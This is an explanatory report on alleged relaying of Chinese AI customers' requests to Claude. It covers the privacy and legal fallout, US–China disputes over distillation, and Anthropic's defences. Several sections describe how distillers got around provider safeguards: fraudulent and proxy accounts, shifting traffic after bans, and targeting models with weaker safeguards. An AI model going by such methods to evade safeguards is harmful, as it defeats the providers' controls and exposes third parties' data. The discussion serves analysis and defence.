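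When a model runs in a harness, an auditor can also measure the actions it takes, such as reading a file or running a command. *AgentProv* (2026) identifies a model by putting it in the same situation repeatedly and comparing how often it takes each action with how often a trusted copy does. This method distinguished all 630 pairs of model versions in the paper's experiments. *AgentProv* argues that actions are a better signal than wording for this kind of service, because each provider's standing instructions affect the wording.

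If a company relays whole coding sessions, all 50 requests in a session go to the same model. The auditor then has one independent observation instead of 50, so must count sessions rather than requests when applying the formula.

### Proof from secure hardware

A company could instead prove which model it runs. Some processors have a trusted execution environment, a protected area that the computer's owner cannot secretly read or alter. The chip computes a hash of the software and weights loaded there and signs it with a key from the manufacturer. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the one for the public weights of, say, Kimi K2.6. Loading Claude would fail this check, and Moonshot doesn't have Claude's weights anyway.

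Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a model by running a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100 chip. The protected version produced 15% fewer tokens per second when handling one request at a time, and less than 3% fewer when handling 64 at once, which is closer to how companies work. Purely mathematical proofs need no special chip but are far slower. Gao and colleagues cite one that took 41 minutes for a single prediction by a small image model.

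The hardware proof has to cover a request's whole route, because a company could show customers a certified machine running Kimi and still send their requests elsewhere. The customer's encrypted connection must end inside the machine's protected area, and outsiders must be able to inspect the software there and confirm that it doesn't forward anything. The proof would then protect users selected for rerouting as well as everyone else, without a sample of answers. It also requires the company's cooperation and trust in the chip's manufacturer.

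Without such proof, customers have to rely on what the company tells them. 林 advises Taiwanese businesses to ask an AI supplier which companies will process their requests, when it switches to other models, and where it keeps the data, though the answers can't prove which model is running.

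## Whose data reached Anthropic, and what is China's regulator investigating?

Anthropic gives five examples of customers whose requests went to Claude through Moonshot or DeepSeek. Four involve a military, a government body or a state-owned company. In most, at least some of the exposed information belonged to someone other than the customer.

### The five examples

| Company | Customer | What the requests contained, according to Anthropic | Who else was exposed |
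|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | A user with likely links to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military | Surveillance data on one person from cameras in Chengdu | The person under surveillance and the sites the cameras cover |
| Moonshot | An engineer building an internal system for a major state-owned company | Internal code and live credentials | Several large Chinese companies |
| DeepSeek | An employee of a Chinese technology company | Specifications, organisation and goals of a flagship AI programme | The employer |
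| DeepSeek | An IT operator working with data from an agency associated with Russia's Ministry of Defence | Live credentials for a Russian government database | The agency and anyone whose records the database holds |
| DeepSeek | Engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese city's police | A tool that checks a person's movements against police records, using national ID numbers | Possibly the people in those records |

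The Chengdu user wanted to know whether the person under surveillance was behaving abnormally. The data included footage from hundreds of surveillance cameras, some outside PLA facilities, a major state-owned company, and institutes affiliated with the defence electronics group CETC. Anthropic doesn't explain why it thinks the user was linked to the PLA.

The two examples with live credentials are the most urgent. These are passwords, keys and similar codes that still worked, so anyone who handled the requests could have tried to log in to the owners' systems until the codes were changed. The damage could extend to everything stored in those systems, most of which was never in a request.

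The technology company's case is awkward for a different reason: Anthropic, which develops AI itself, received detailed plans for that company's AI programme. Anthropic doesn't name the company, and there is no evidence that it used the plans.

In the police case, Anthropic describes what the tool does but doesn't say that the requests contained any citizen's records. Engineers often build such systems with invented test data. If they did so here, Anthropic would have learned how the police work but nothing about particular people.

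Anthropic presumably chose these examples because they were striking. It had many requests to choose from, including almost 300,000 from Moonshot over ten days. A more typical customer would be the programmer with the failing test, whose request might contain an employer's code and perhaps a few colleagues' names and email addresses. Anthropic doesn't estimate how many people's data it received through Moonshot or DeepSeek.

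Anthropic gives a rough number of affected users only for Xiaomi. According to Anthropic, the conversations that Xiaomi replayed contained names, contact details, corporate data and other sensitive information from hundreds of its users, in at least a dozen languages. The case description ties these users to Xiaomi, but Anthropic's general account of distillation gives nearly the same description just after naming DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot together, so a reader could easily attribute them to all three. Anthropic says it has no indication that Xiaomi exposed the data of people from the United States, but it gives no such assurance about Europeans.

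### What relaying does to confidentiality

A programmer who sends code to Kimi expects Moonshot to receive it. Relaying the code to Claude adds at least two more recipients, the proxy service and Anthropic. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it protects a request only while it travels between servers. Moonshot has to decrypt the request before Kimi can process it, and a proxy service normally decrypts it again to send it on under one of its own accounts.

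The proxy service may well be the most worrying recipient. Customers don't know it exists, so they can't ask it to delete anything. Some of the requests contained working passwords, and Anthropic says some proxy operators sell the conversations they save. It doesn't say whether the service Moonshot used kept copies.

Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly kept copies of the exchanges for training, which creates a further risk because language models sometimes memorise unusual strings from their training data and later reproduce them. If a company trained a model on an exchange containing a password and then published the weights, anyone could try to extract the password. Developers usually filter out such strings, and there is no public evidence of such a leak here.

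It is less clear what customers had agreed to. DeepSeek's privacy policy in early 2025 acknowledged that the company stored data on servers in China, according to Fortune (2025). That worried many Western users, but an engineer working for the Chinese police may have seen it as a reason to choose DeepSeek over an American model. Sending the engineer's requests to Claude would have defeated that purpose. But a statement that data is stored in China doesn't promise that no copy will go elsewhere.

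Customers who pasted surveillance records or a client's passwords into a commercial AI service had also taken a risk, because they were already disclosing that data to an outside company, possibly against their employer's rules. Most Kimi and DeepSeek models have public weights, so an organisation with enough hardware could have run one on its own machines and sent nothing to either company. The people who appear in the data, such as the person in Chengdu, had no say in where it was sent.

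### Which laws the companies may have broken

Anthropic says the practices are probably inconsistent with privacy laws, but doesn't name any. The most relevant Chinese laws are the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) and the Data Security Law, both in force since 2021, together with the internet regulator's 2024 rules on sending data abroad. For customers in the European Union, the main law is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR).

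| Rule | What it requires | If the allegations are true | What is uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIPL, Articles 23 and 39 | Telling people who will receive their information and obtaining separate consent | Probable breach wherever requests contained personal information | What the companies told customers, and whether they had a legal basis other than consent |
| PIPL, Article 38, and the 2024 rules | A security assessment, a standard contract or certification for many transfers abroad | Probable breach for sensitive information | How many people's information left China |
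| PIPL, Article 36 | Keeping personal information handled by state bodies in China unless a transfer passes a security assessment | Possible breach in the police case | Whether the requests contained real records, and who would be responsible |
| Data Security Law, Article 31 | Following special export rules for "important data" | Possible breach in the Chengdu case | Whether the authorities had classified the data as important |
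| China's 2023 measures on generative AI, Article 11 | Not illegally giving users' inputs to others | Probable breach if the transfer broke another law | How the regulator interprets "illegally" |
| GDPR, Articles 13 and 44 to 49 | Telling people about recipients and protecting data sent outside the EU | Probable breach for European customers' personal data | Whether Moonshot or DeepSeek relayed any |

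The PIPL's consent rule is the hardest for the companies to meet. It requires separate consent, meaning agreement to this particular disclosure, so a general clause about suppliers in the terms of service would not be enough. The law also requires the company to identify the recipient, so a notice would have had to name Anthropic, which had banned both companies from using Claude.

The PIPL also allows a company to process information without consent when this is necessary to perform a contract with the person concerned. Moonshot could invoke this exception, but its customers had contracted for Kimi, which Moonshot could run itself, so sending their requests to Claude wasn't necessary. The exception also doesn't cover people who appear in the data but have no contract with Moonshot.

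If a business customer decides why and how to process its clients' information, the PIPL treats the AI company as a contractor, which cannot pass the work to another contractor without the business's consent. Once the AI company saves the exchange to train its own model, it is processing the information for its own purposes and needs its own legal basis.

In general, a Chinese company that doesn't operate critical infrastructure may send ordinary personal information about fewer than 100,000 people abroad in a calendar year without a security assessment, a standard contract or certification. From 100,000 people it needs a standard contract or certification, and from a million it needs a security assessment. The number of relayed requests doesn't show which of these rules applies, because one person can send hundreds of requests, any of which can describe hundreds of other people.

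The limits are much stricter for sensitive information. The company normally needs a standard contract or certification to send even one person's sensitive information abroad, and a security assessment once the total reaches 10,000 people. The PIPL lists a person's movements as an example of sensitive information, so the records of the one person in Chengdu could alone have required a contract or certification. Moonshot is very unlikely to have signed a standard contract with Anthropic while using fraudulent accounts to get around Anthropic's ban.

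Much of the data Anthropic describes, such as passwords for a company's systems, internal code and plans for an AI programme, isn't personal information. It mostly comes under contract and trade-secret law, and in some cases under the Data Security Law. That law's strictest export rules cover "important data", which later regulations define as data whose leak could directly endanger national security, the economy, social stability or public health and safety. The positions and recordings of cameras outside military sites seem to fit this definition. But under the 2024 rules, a company need not seek an assessment for data as "important" unless the authorities have notified it that the data is important or published a classification saying so. Moonshot may not have received such a notice, or even known what the customer had uploaded.

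Some of the Chengdu data may come under other rules, because the Data Security Law leaves state secrets to a separate law and military data to rules made by the Central Military Commission. If officials decide that the camera records were state secrets, the user who uploaded them could be in more trouble than Moonshot.

European law matters less to the published cases, because none of the five customers is identifiably European. The GDPR still applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. In June 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner applied it to DeepSeek, concluding that the company was unlawfully transferring German users' data to China.

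A general clause about suppliers would help Moonshot and DeepSeek more under the GDPR than under the PIPL, because a European privacy notice can name categories of recipients instead of each one. But the companies would still usually need a legal safeguard to send Europeans' data from China to the United States, such as standard contractual clauses agreed with the recipient, and they had no legitimate contract with Anthropic. A European business that put its clients' data into either service might also have to explain why it chose a supplier it couldn't supervise.

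A serious breach of the PIPL can bring a fine of up to 50 million yuan (about $7 million) or 5% of the previous year's turnover. The Data Security Law allows fines of up to 10 million yuan for illegally exporting important data. The GDPR allows fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Chinese authorities can also suspend a service, which would probably hurt a young company more than a fine.

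### Anthropic's own handling of the data

The people in these examples had not agreed to Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic received their text, examined it and published descriptions of what some of them were doing. Chinese commentators have criticised both this and Anthropic's wider handling of users' data.

TMTPost objected to how much Anthropic knows about users' conversations, and Anthropic reportedly replied that automated classifiers do the monitoring, which explains only part of what happened. A classifier can flag a suspicious request, but to write that an engineer was building a particular kind of system for a state-owned company, an investigator must have read the conversation or had a model summarise it.

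Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, made a harsher attack in 凤凰网's *3年13次修改用户隐私协议，Anthropic将全球用户数据交给美情报机构* (2026). In English, the title is "13 Privacy Policy Revisions in 3 Years: Anthropic Gives Global User Data to US Intelligence Agencies". Yuyuan Tantian objects to a rule that Anthropic must keep users' interactions for 30 days for safety checks, with no opt-out. It also says the privacy policy lets Anthropic share user data with US intelligence agencies without any legal process whenever Anthropic considers this necessary.

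The article doesn't quote the clause it relies on, and its title claims more than its evidence supports. American technology companies commonly reserve the right to disclose data to prevent fraud or serious harm, which is different from handing over everyone's data. The article also cites two Anthropic job advertisements from July for threat intelligence managers, which gave preference to applicants with Top Secret clearance and fluency in languages such as Mandarin or Russian. These show that Anthropic wanted people with intelligence experience, but not what data it shares.

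The underlying worry is still reasonable. Anthropic says it shared intelligence from the operations in its report "with authorities and industry partners, where appropriate". It doesn't name the authorities or say whether it shared anything from the five customers' requests, so a Chinese official would have to assume that the US government might have the Chengdu data.

How long Anthropic keeps such text is also unclear. In 2025, its published policy was to delete most API customers' text within 30 days, but it could keep text for up to two years if its systems had flagged it for breaking usage rules. Relayed requests might well fall under the two-year limit, since Anthropic was investigating the accounts that sent them.

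Anthropic might have trained Claude on some of the requests. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has used conversations for training by default since September 2025. That default applies to consumer accounts, while Anthropic's terms for API customers have ruled out training on their text. Proxy services use both kinds of access, and Anthropic doesn't say which kind the relayed requests came through or whether it kept them out of its training data.

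Anthropic's best reply is that it never sought this information. Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly sent it through accounts that hid where it came from, and Anthropic couldn't find out whose it was, or who was responsible, without looking at it. In its report, Anthropic makes a related argument about biological research, where some users reached Claude through services that kept no record of their text. It says it needs data retention, among other things, to identify misuse and offer its models safely. Publishing the report also gave Moonshot's and DeepSeek's customers a chance to learn that their requests had been relayed, which the two companies had apparently not told them. Anthropic did not name the customers or the organisations they worked for.

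This is a good defence of reading the requests, and a fair one of publishing something about them. Anthropic could have shown that relaying exposed sensitive data without naming Chengdu or listing the kinds of sites the cameras covered, although a vaguer account would have been less convincing. The defence is weakest on what Anthropic did next, because Anthropic doesn't say that it deleted the customers' text after the investigation or tried to warn the companies whose live credentials it had seen. It would have been odd for an American company to warn a Russian defence agency, but a Chinese technology company could have changed its passwords if Anthropic had sent it a short message.

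Anthropic also openly values what it learns this way. It says of the biology cases that researchers "inadvertently disclose secrets that contain valuable defensive information". The passage is about detecting biological threats, but Anthropic's Chinese critics are worried about the same kind of access.

### The regulator's investigation

The exposed data quickly became an issue in China. On 12 September, Caixin ran a headline about Anthropic's claim that Chinese models had leaked Chinese users' data to the company. Ten days later, The Information reported that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot.

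The regulator summoned all seven companies Anthropic had accused, according to Jing Yang, one of the story's two reporters, whom Stan quotes. Yang wrote that the investigation then "quickly zeroed in on DeepSeek and Moonshot" because of the examples in Anthropic's report. Officials had questioned staff at both companies but not decided on any penalty.

*媒體：中國調查深度求索與月之暗面數據安全問題* (2026), a summary of Western technology reports by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, adds that officials went to both companies' offices and interviewed executives and other employees to assess how serious the leak was. According to Sputnik, the government feared that the relaying had exposed sensitive military, police and corporate data to the American side and broken China's data security rules. The Israeli news site ynet's *סערה בסין* (2026) likewise says that the authorities are examining how the information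 reached Claude and whether the companies broke the law on data transfers.

These accounts are not independent confirmation. The Information's sources are unnamed, Sputnik is summarising other outlets, and Stan notes that The Next Web had not itself verified the story. Still, the reported steps are specific and plausible. Clubic's *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (2026) also reports that other AI companies have started their own audits, which is sensible if they expect the regulator to ask them similar questions.

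The regulator's choice of targets suggests that it cares more about state and corporate secrets than about the volume of distillation. The investigation doesn't focus on Alibaba, which accounts for most of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. It doesn't focus on Xiaomi either, even though Anthropic describes ordinary people's personal data most clearly in Xiaomi's case. One possible reason is that many of Xiaomi's affected users came through routing services popular abroad. China's 2024 rules generally exempt personal information that a company collects outside China, processes in China and sends abroad again, as long as the company adds no personal information or important data from inside China. Xiaomi might still have breached the PIPL or foreign privacy laws, but the national-security concern would be smaller.

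The Cyberspace Administration is well placed to establish what happened. Stan says it licenses AI services for the Chinese market, polices data leaving the country and can order companies to withdraw products, all without going to court. It can ask for the servers' logs, the routing software, the notices shown to customers and any payments to a proxy service. It could use these to work out how many people's information left China, which Anthropic can't do from its side. It could also check for an innocent explanation, such as a reseller posing as Moonshot.

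The public may not see the findings. A detailed decision would confirm that sensitive Chinese data had reached an American company, at a time when Beijing was publicly rejecting American accusations about distillation. The regulator could also order changes privately, or hand any part involving state secrets to other authorities.

English and Chinese news coverage shows no penalty, formal finding or end to the investigation by early December 2026. About ten weeks without an announced outcome is not long for a case of this kind. The same regulator announced its review of the ride-hailing company Didi in July 2021 and took more than a year to reach a decision. It then fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan, about $1.2 billion, and two of its executives a million yuan each.

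## What did Anthropic and the two governments do?

Anthropic accused the two companies of relaying requests seven months into a public dispute about distillation. Most of what the American and Chinese governments said and did in 2026, before and after the accusation, was about distillation or advanced chips.

### The first accusations

OpenAI complained first, in a memo on 12 February to the House of Representatives' committee on China that accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to a Bloomberg story in Taipei Times (2026), OpenAI said it had detected "new, obfuscated methods" for getting past its defences. It had begun raising the problem privately soon after DeepSeek released R1. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, reports that OpenAI attributed the methods to DeepSeek employees. Caixin Global (2026) reports that OpenAI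 also told the House most activity of this kind came from China, with occasional traces from Russia.

Anthropic followed on 23 February with figures for three laboratories. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, very unevenly divided:

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Share of the total | What the requests were for, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million | about 79% | Coding and tool use |
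| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | about 21% | Coding, tool use, data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | less than 1% | Reasoning, grading answers and rewording politically sensitive questions |

Anthropic said the laboratories had written these prompts themselves, in repetitive patterns unlike ordinary use. It said DeepSeek had asked Claude for "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid such subjects. MiniMax was still collecting answers when Anthropic released a new model, and MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

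Gal Elbaz, co-founder of the security company Oligo, said in CyberScoop's *Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of trying to illicitly take Claude’s capabilities* that the practice essentially steals Anthropic's intellectual property, computing power and effort. Whether "stealing" is the right word became one of the main points of dispute.

The White House took up the complaint in April. Michael Kratsios, President Donald Trump's science and technology adviser, said that distillation let foreign companies release models that seemed to match American ones at a fraction of the cost. He added that it could remove guardrails meant to keep a model's answers "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 5 June, a presidential memorandum directed government agencies to develop partnerships with AI companies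 to counter malicious distillation. That month, Anthropic complained to the Senate that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts.

The US government already had a tougher measure available, which was to add DeepSeek to the Commerce Department's Entity List. American companies need a licence to export to any organisation on the list. An interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese companies, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026).

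### Did Moonshot use Fable to build Kimi K3?

On 22 July, six days after Kimi K3's launch, Kratsios accused Moonshot on X of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5, on a large scale. He also said Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips abroad. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, called the distillation "a heist of invaluable American Intellectual Property".

Chow (2026) reports in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that Fable's answers had gone into K3. Shen reports that several AI experts called the accusations "political" or "reckless" and pointed out that a model's output isn't copyrighted. That is a reasonable objection to Helberg's language, but it doesn't refute the underlying complaint, because a company can break a contract or use false identities without infringing copyright.

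Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS", since Fable had become public on 1 July and K3 had launched, by Xian's dating, on 15 July. This is a good argument against giving Fable much credit for K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) and must have been in training long before July. But Moonshot could have added a small set of Fable's answers near the end of training, and researchers disagreed about whether the dates left enough time for that.

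Anthropic's September report gives the accusation little support. It covers activity disrupted up to August, and Anthropic says the distillation campaigns it traced to particular laboratories targeted Opus-class models. The only attempt to distill Fable that the report describes was by Zhipu. Anthropic would have had good reason to publicise a successful campaign by Moonshot against its best public model, so its silence counts against the claim. The government may have had evidence from another source, such as a company that resells access to Claude, but it had not shown any when Kratsios made the accusation.

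MOFCOM, China's commerce ministry, replied on 27 July to American threats of investigations and sanctions. CSET calls this the Chinese government's first direct response to the accusation about K3. The ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and double standards, saying that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also argued that Chinese models were coming out very close to their American rivals and already led in some areas.

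The charge of double standards is partly fair, since American companies do train on Chinese models' answers. But Moonshot lets anyone download the weights of most of its models, whereas Anthropic bars Chinese companies from using Claude and says they got in through fraudulent accounts. In its statement, the ministry doesn't address how the companies got access.

The ministry also cited nearly 200 US startups that had asked their government not to cut off access to Chinese open models. On 24 July, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, published a joint letter as part of what Caixin Global describes as a powerful coalition of technology companies opposed to the US government's hard line. These companies had commercial reasons to object, because startups save money by using open models and Nvidia sells the chips that run them.

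### The advisory of 8 September

Three US agencies, the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), then made the accusation in much more detail. In a joint advisory, they accused Chinese developers of distilling American models on an industrial scale and named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (as Z.ai). The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

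According to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, the advisory says DeepSeek used a dozen American models, including four versions of Claude, to generate training data. It says Moonshot distilled 18 American models, including Fable 5, for Kimi K2 and K3. The advisory also challenges the $5.6 million training cost that helped make DeepSeek famous, saying the figure leaves out the cost of data acquired through malicious distillation.

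The agencies call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. A count of tokens can't support that claim, because it depends on how much the models improved. Several people who build open models think distillation matters much less than the agencies claim.

The agencies are more careful about the Chinese government's role, saying the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that being aware of the campaigns is different from directing them.

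The advisory and Anthropic's report, published two days later, both name DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax and Zhipu. Only the agencies name StepFun, and only Anthropic names Xiaomi and SenseTime. The overlap may not be independent confirmation, because Anthropic said in February that it was giving technical indicators to the authorities, and the agencies may have relied on them for what they say about Claude. The agencies' claims about GPT, Gemini and Grok presumably rest on other companies' records.

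The Chinese government rejected the advisory the next day. Foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning told the US to "refrain from making unfounded accusations or smears" and attributed China's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026). The commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. It promised "resolute countermeasures" if the US used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the state-run Global Times. None of the six companies answered The Next Web's requests for comment.

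Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping planned to hold talks later in September, and AI governance was likely to be on the agenda. Gizmodo's *U.S. Agencies Issue Stern Rebuke of China-Based AI Companies Over Alleged Distillation* suggests that the coming talks explain the timing of the advisory. That may be right, but an advisory this detailed would have taken some time to prepare, and K3's success in July had already given the agencies a reason to write one.

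### What changed on 10 September

CyberScoop and The Next Web describe the advisory at length, but neither mentions Chinese companies using Claude to answer their own customers. Anthropic added that accusation two days later. The earlier accusations involved harm to American AI companies, and this one also involved harm to the Chinese companies' own customers.

The Chinese government's standard reply, that distillation is common everywhere, didn't address the new complaint that customers who chose a Chinese model had passwords or surveillance footage sent to an American company. China's internet regulator soon began investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot, The Information reported, while the government continued to reject American complaints about distillation. The investigation is the clearest official response to the relaying itself.

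American officials had less reason to treat relaying as a separate problem. To them, it was another way for Chinese companies to collect Claude's answers, and most of the customers in Anthropic's examples were in China.

### Anthropic's countermeasures

Anthropic combines several defences because it doesn't expect any one to be enough. When it finds accounts that belong to a proxy service, it tries to identify the organisation behind the activity before banning the accounts, so that it can act against all of that organisation's accounts together.

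When requests are relayed, evidence about the accounts is likely to be more useful than the text of any one request, because the requests come from many customers doing ordinary work. A laboratory that writes its own prompts, by contrast, tends to send thousands of similar ones.

Tracing an organisation takes time, and customers' data keeps arriving until Anthropic blocks the traffic. Anthropic doesn't say how long it watched Moonshot's or DeepSeek's accounts before acting. A quick ban would have protected more customers but might have left Anthropic unable to say who was responsible.

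Anthropic also runs classifiers, programs that examine requests for signs that someone is collecting training data. When it is confident that a set of requests belongs to a distillation campaign, it blocks them and bans the accounts. It strengthened these classifiers when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic can also require proof of identity from users who seem to be reselling Claude or connecting from a banned country, and it bans those who don't provide it. In February, it had already tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and startups, the types that fraudsters exploited most often.

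Claude now also summarises its internal reasoning before responding, which makes saved transcripts less useful for training. Experiments in *The Distillation Game* suggest that this will hinder distillation but not prevent it. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic introduced "preserved thinking", which stops new API accounts from changing the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning in a conversation. Anthropic says it is also introducing new defences against the method Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly used to recover reasoning traces.

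### Have the defences worked?

Anthropic describes some individual results but gives no overall measurement, such as the amount of distillation before and after a new safeguard. Fable's safeguards led Zhipu to switch to models that its employees thought had weaker safeguards, so Anthropic protected Fable without stopping the campaign.

Bans have had similarly limited effects. After Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that Alibaba was using, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another group of accounts. The operator of the platform for virus researchers was banned in May and regained access within days. Bans probably still make distillation more expensive and less reliable, but Anthropic hasn't published figures for either effect.

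The totals in Anthropic's two disclosures are also discouraging. Anthropic attributed 16 million exchanges to three laboratories in February and about 190 million to five in September. Moonshot's total rose nearly sevenfold, from 3.4 million to 23 million. Anthropic's February defences clearly didn't end the practice, though they may have limited it, and some of the increase may come from better detection. Anthropic didn't say what period the February totals cover, so daily rates can't be compared. The September totals all end in July or earlier, so they can't be used to judge later safeguards.

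Anthropic says even less about how its measures affect legitimate users. It doesn't publish how often its classifiers block innocent customers or how many honest users fail identity checks. Some drawbacks follow from how the measures work. Developers who see only a summary of Claude's reasoning have less information to work out why it made a mistake. Preserved thinking could cause problems for software that edits earlier parts of a conversation for ordinary reasons, such as shortening a long history. Anthropic applies it only to new API accounts, so established customers shouldn't have to rewrite their programs.

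When Anthropic closes a proxy network's accounts, the network's other customers can also lose access, even if they have no part in the dispute. Anthropic's terms may already forbid them to use Claude, but most of them are not distilling anything.

The agencies' advisory recommends a more troubling defence, in which AI companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers without telling them, but inform legitimate researchers. The Next Web objects that ordinary customers who were wrongly suspected would get worse answers and have no way to know.

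Relaying makes that objection stronger, because Anthropic could harm an innocent person even if it identified the right account. Suppose it recognised an account that Moonshot was using and deliberately began returning slightly faulty code. If Moonshot was relaying live requests, a programmer who had asked Kimi for help would end up using that code without knowing Anthropic was involved. Blocking the request would be safer, since Moonshot would have to answer with its own model or report an error.

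Anthropic doesn't list secretly altered answers among its defences. In February, it said it was developing safeguards that would make Claude's output less useful for illicit distillation "without degrading the experience for legitimate customers". Anthropic doesn't say whether someone whose requests are relayed to Claude counts as a legitimate customer.

### What followed in the autumn

In November, the US government imposed new restrictions concerning chips. The Commerce Department added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, and six other companies in Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand to the Entity List. The department cited a "significant risk" that they would help divert advanced computing equipment to unauthorised users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026). It didn't state in the rule that any diversion had occurred. Exporters now need a licence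 to send these companies any item covered by US export rules, and officials will normally refuse it. The seven companies don't include Moonshot, DeepSeek or any other laboratory that Anthropic accused.

Restrictions of this kind could still hurt Moonshot, which uses computing power outside China. It usually releases a major model about every six months, but expects the interval to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This worst-case forecast does not cover the effect of losing access to Claude's answers, which is harder to estimate. The two losses would probably make each other worse, because a company short of chips has more use for training data that another company's model has already produced.

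Businesses had strong reasons to keep using Chinese models. According to Fortune (2026), Chinese companies made the five most used models on the routing service OpenRouter in mid-July, and six of the top ten. The coding company Cursor said it had built its model Composer 2 on Kimi, and Airbnb's chief executive said in 2025 that the company used Alibaba's Qwen for customer service. No routing service appears to have announced that it was dropping Moonshot or DeepSeek because of the relaying.

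A routing service may not need to drop the models to protect its customers from relaying. It can send requests for Kimi K2.6 to a host that runs the public weights, so that they never reach Moonshot's servers. Cursor's use of Kimi as a foundation for its own model also doesn't require Moonshot to answer Cursor's customers' requests. Changing hosts doesn't address distillation, because any benefit Kimi gained from Claude's answers is already in its weights. A business that objects to distillation would have to stop using the model.
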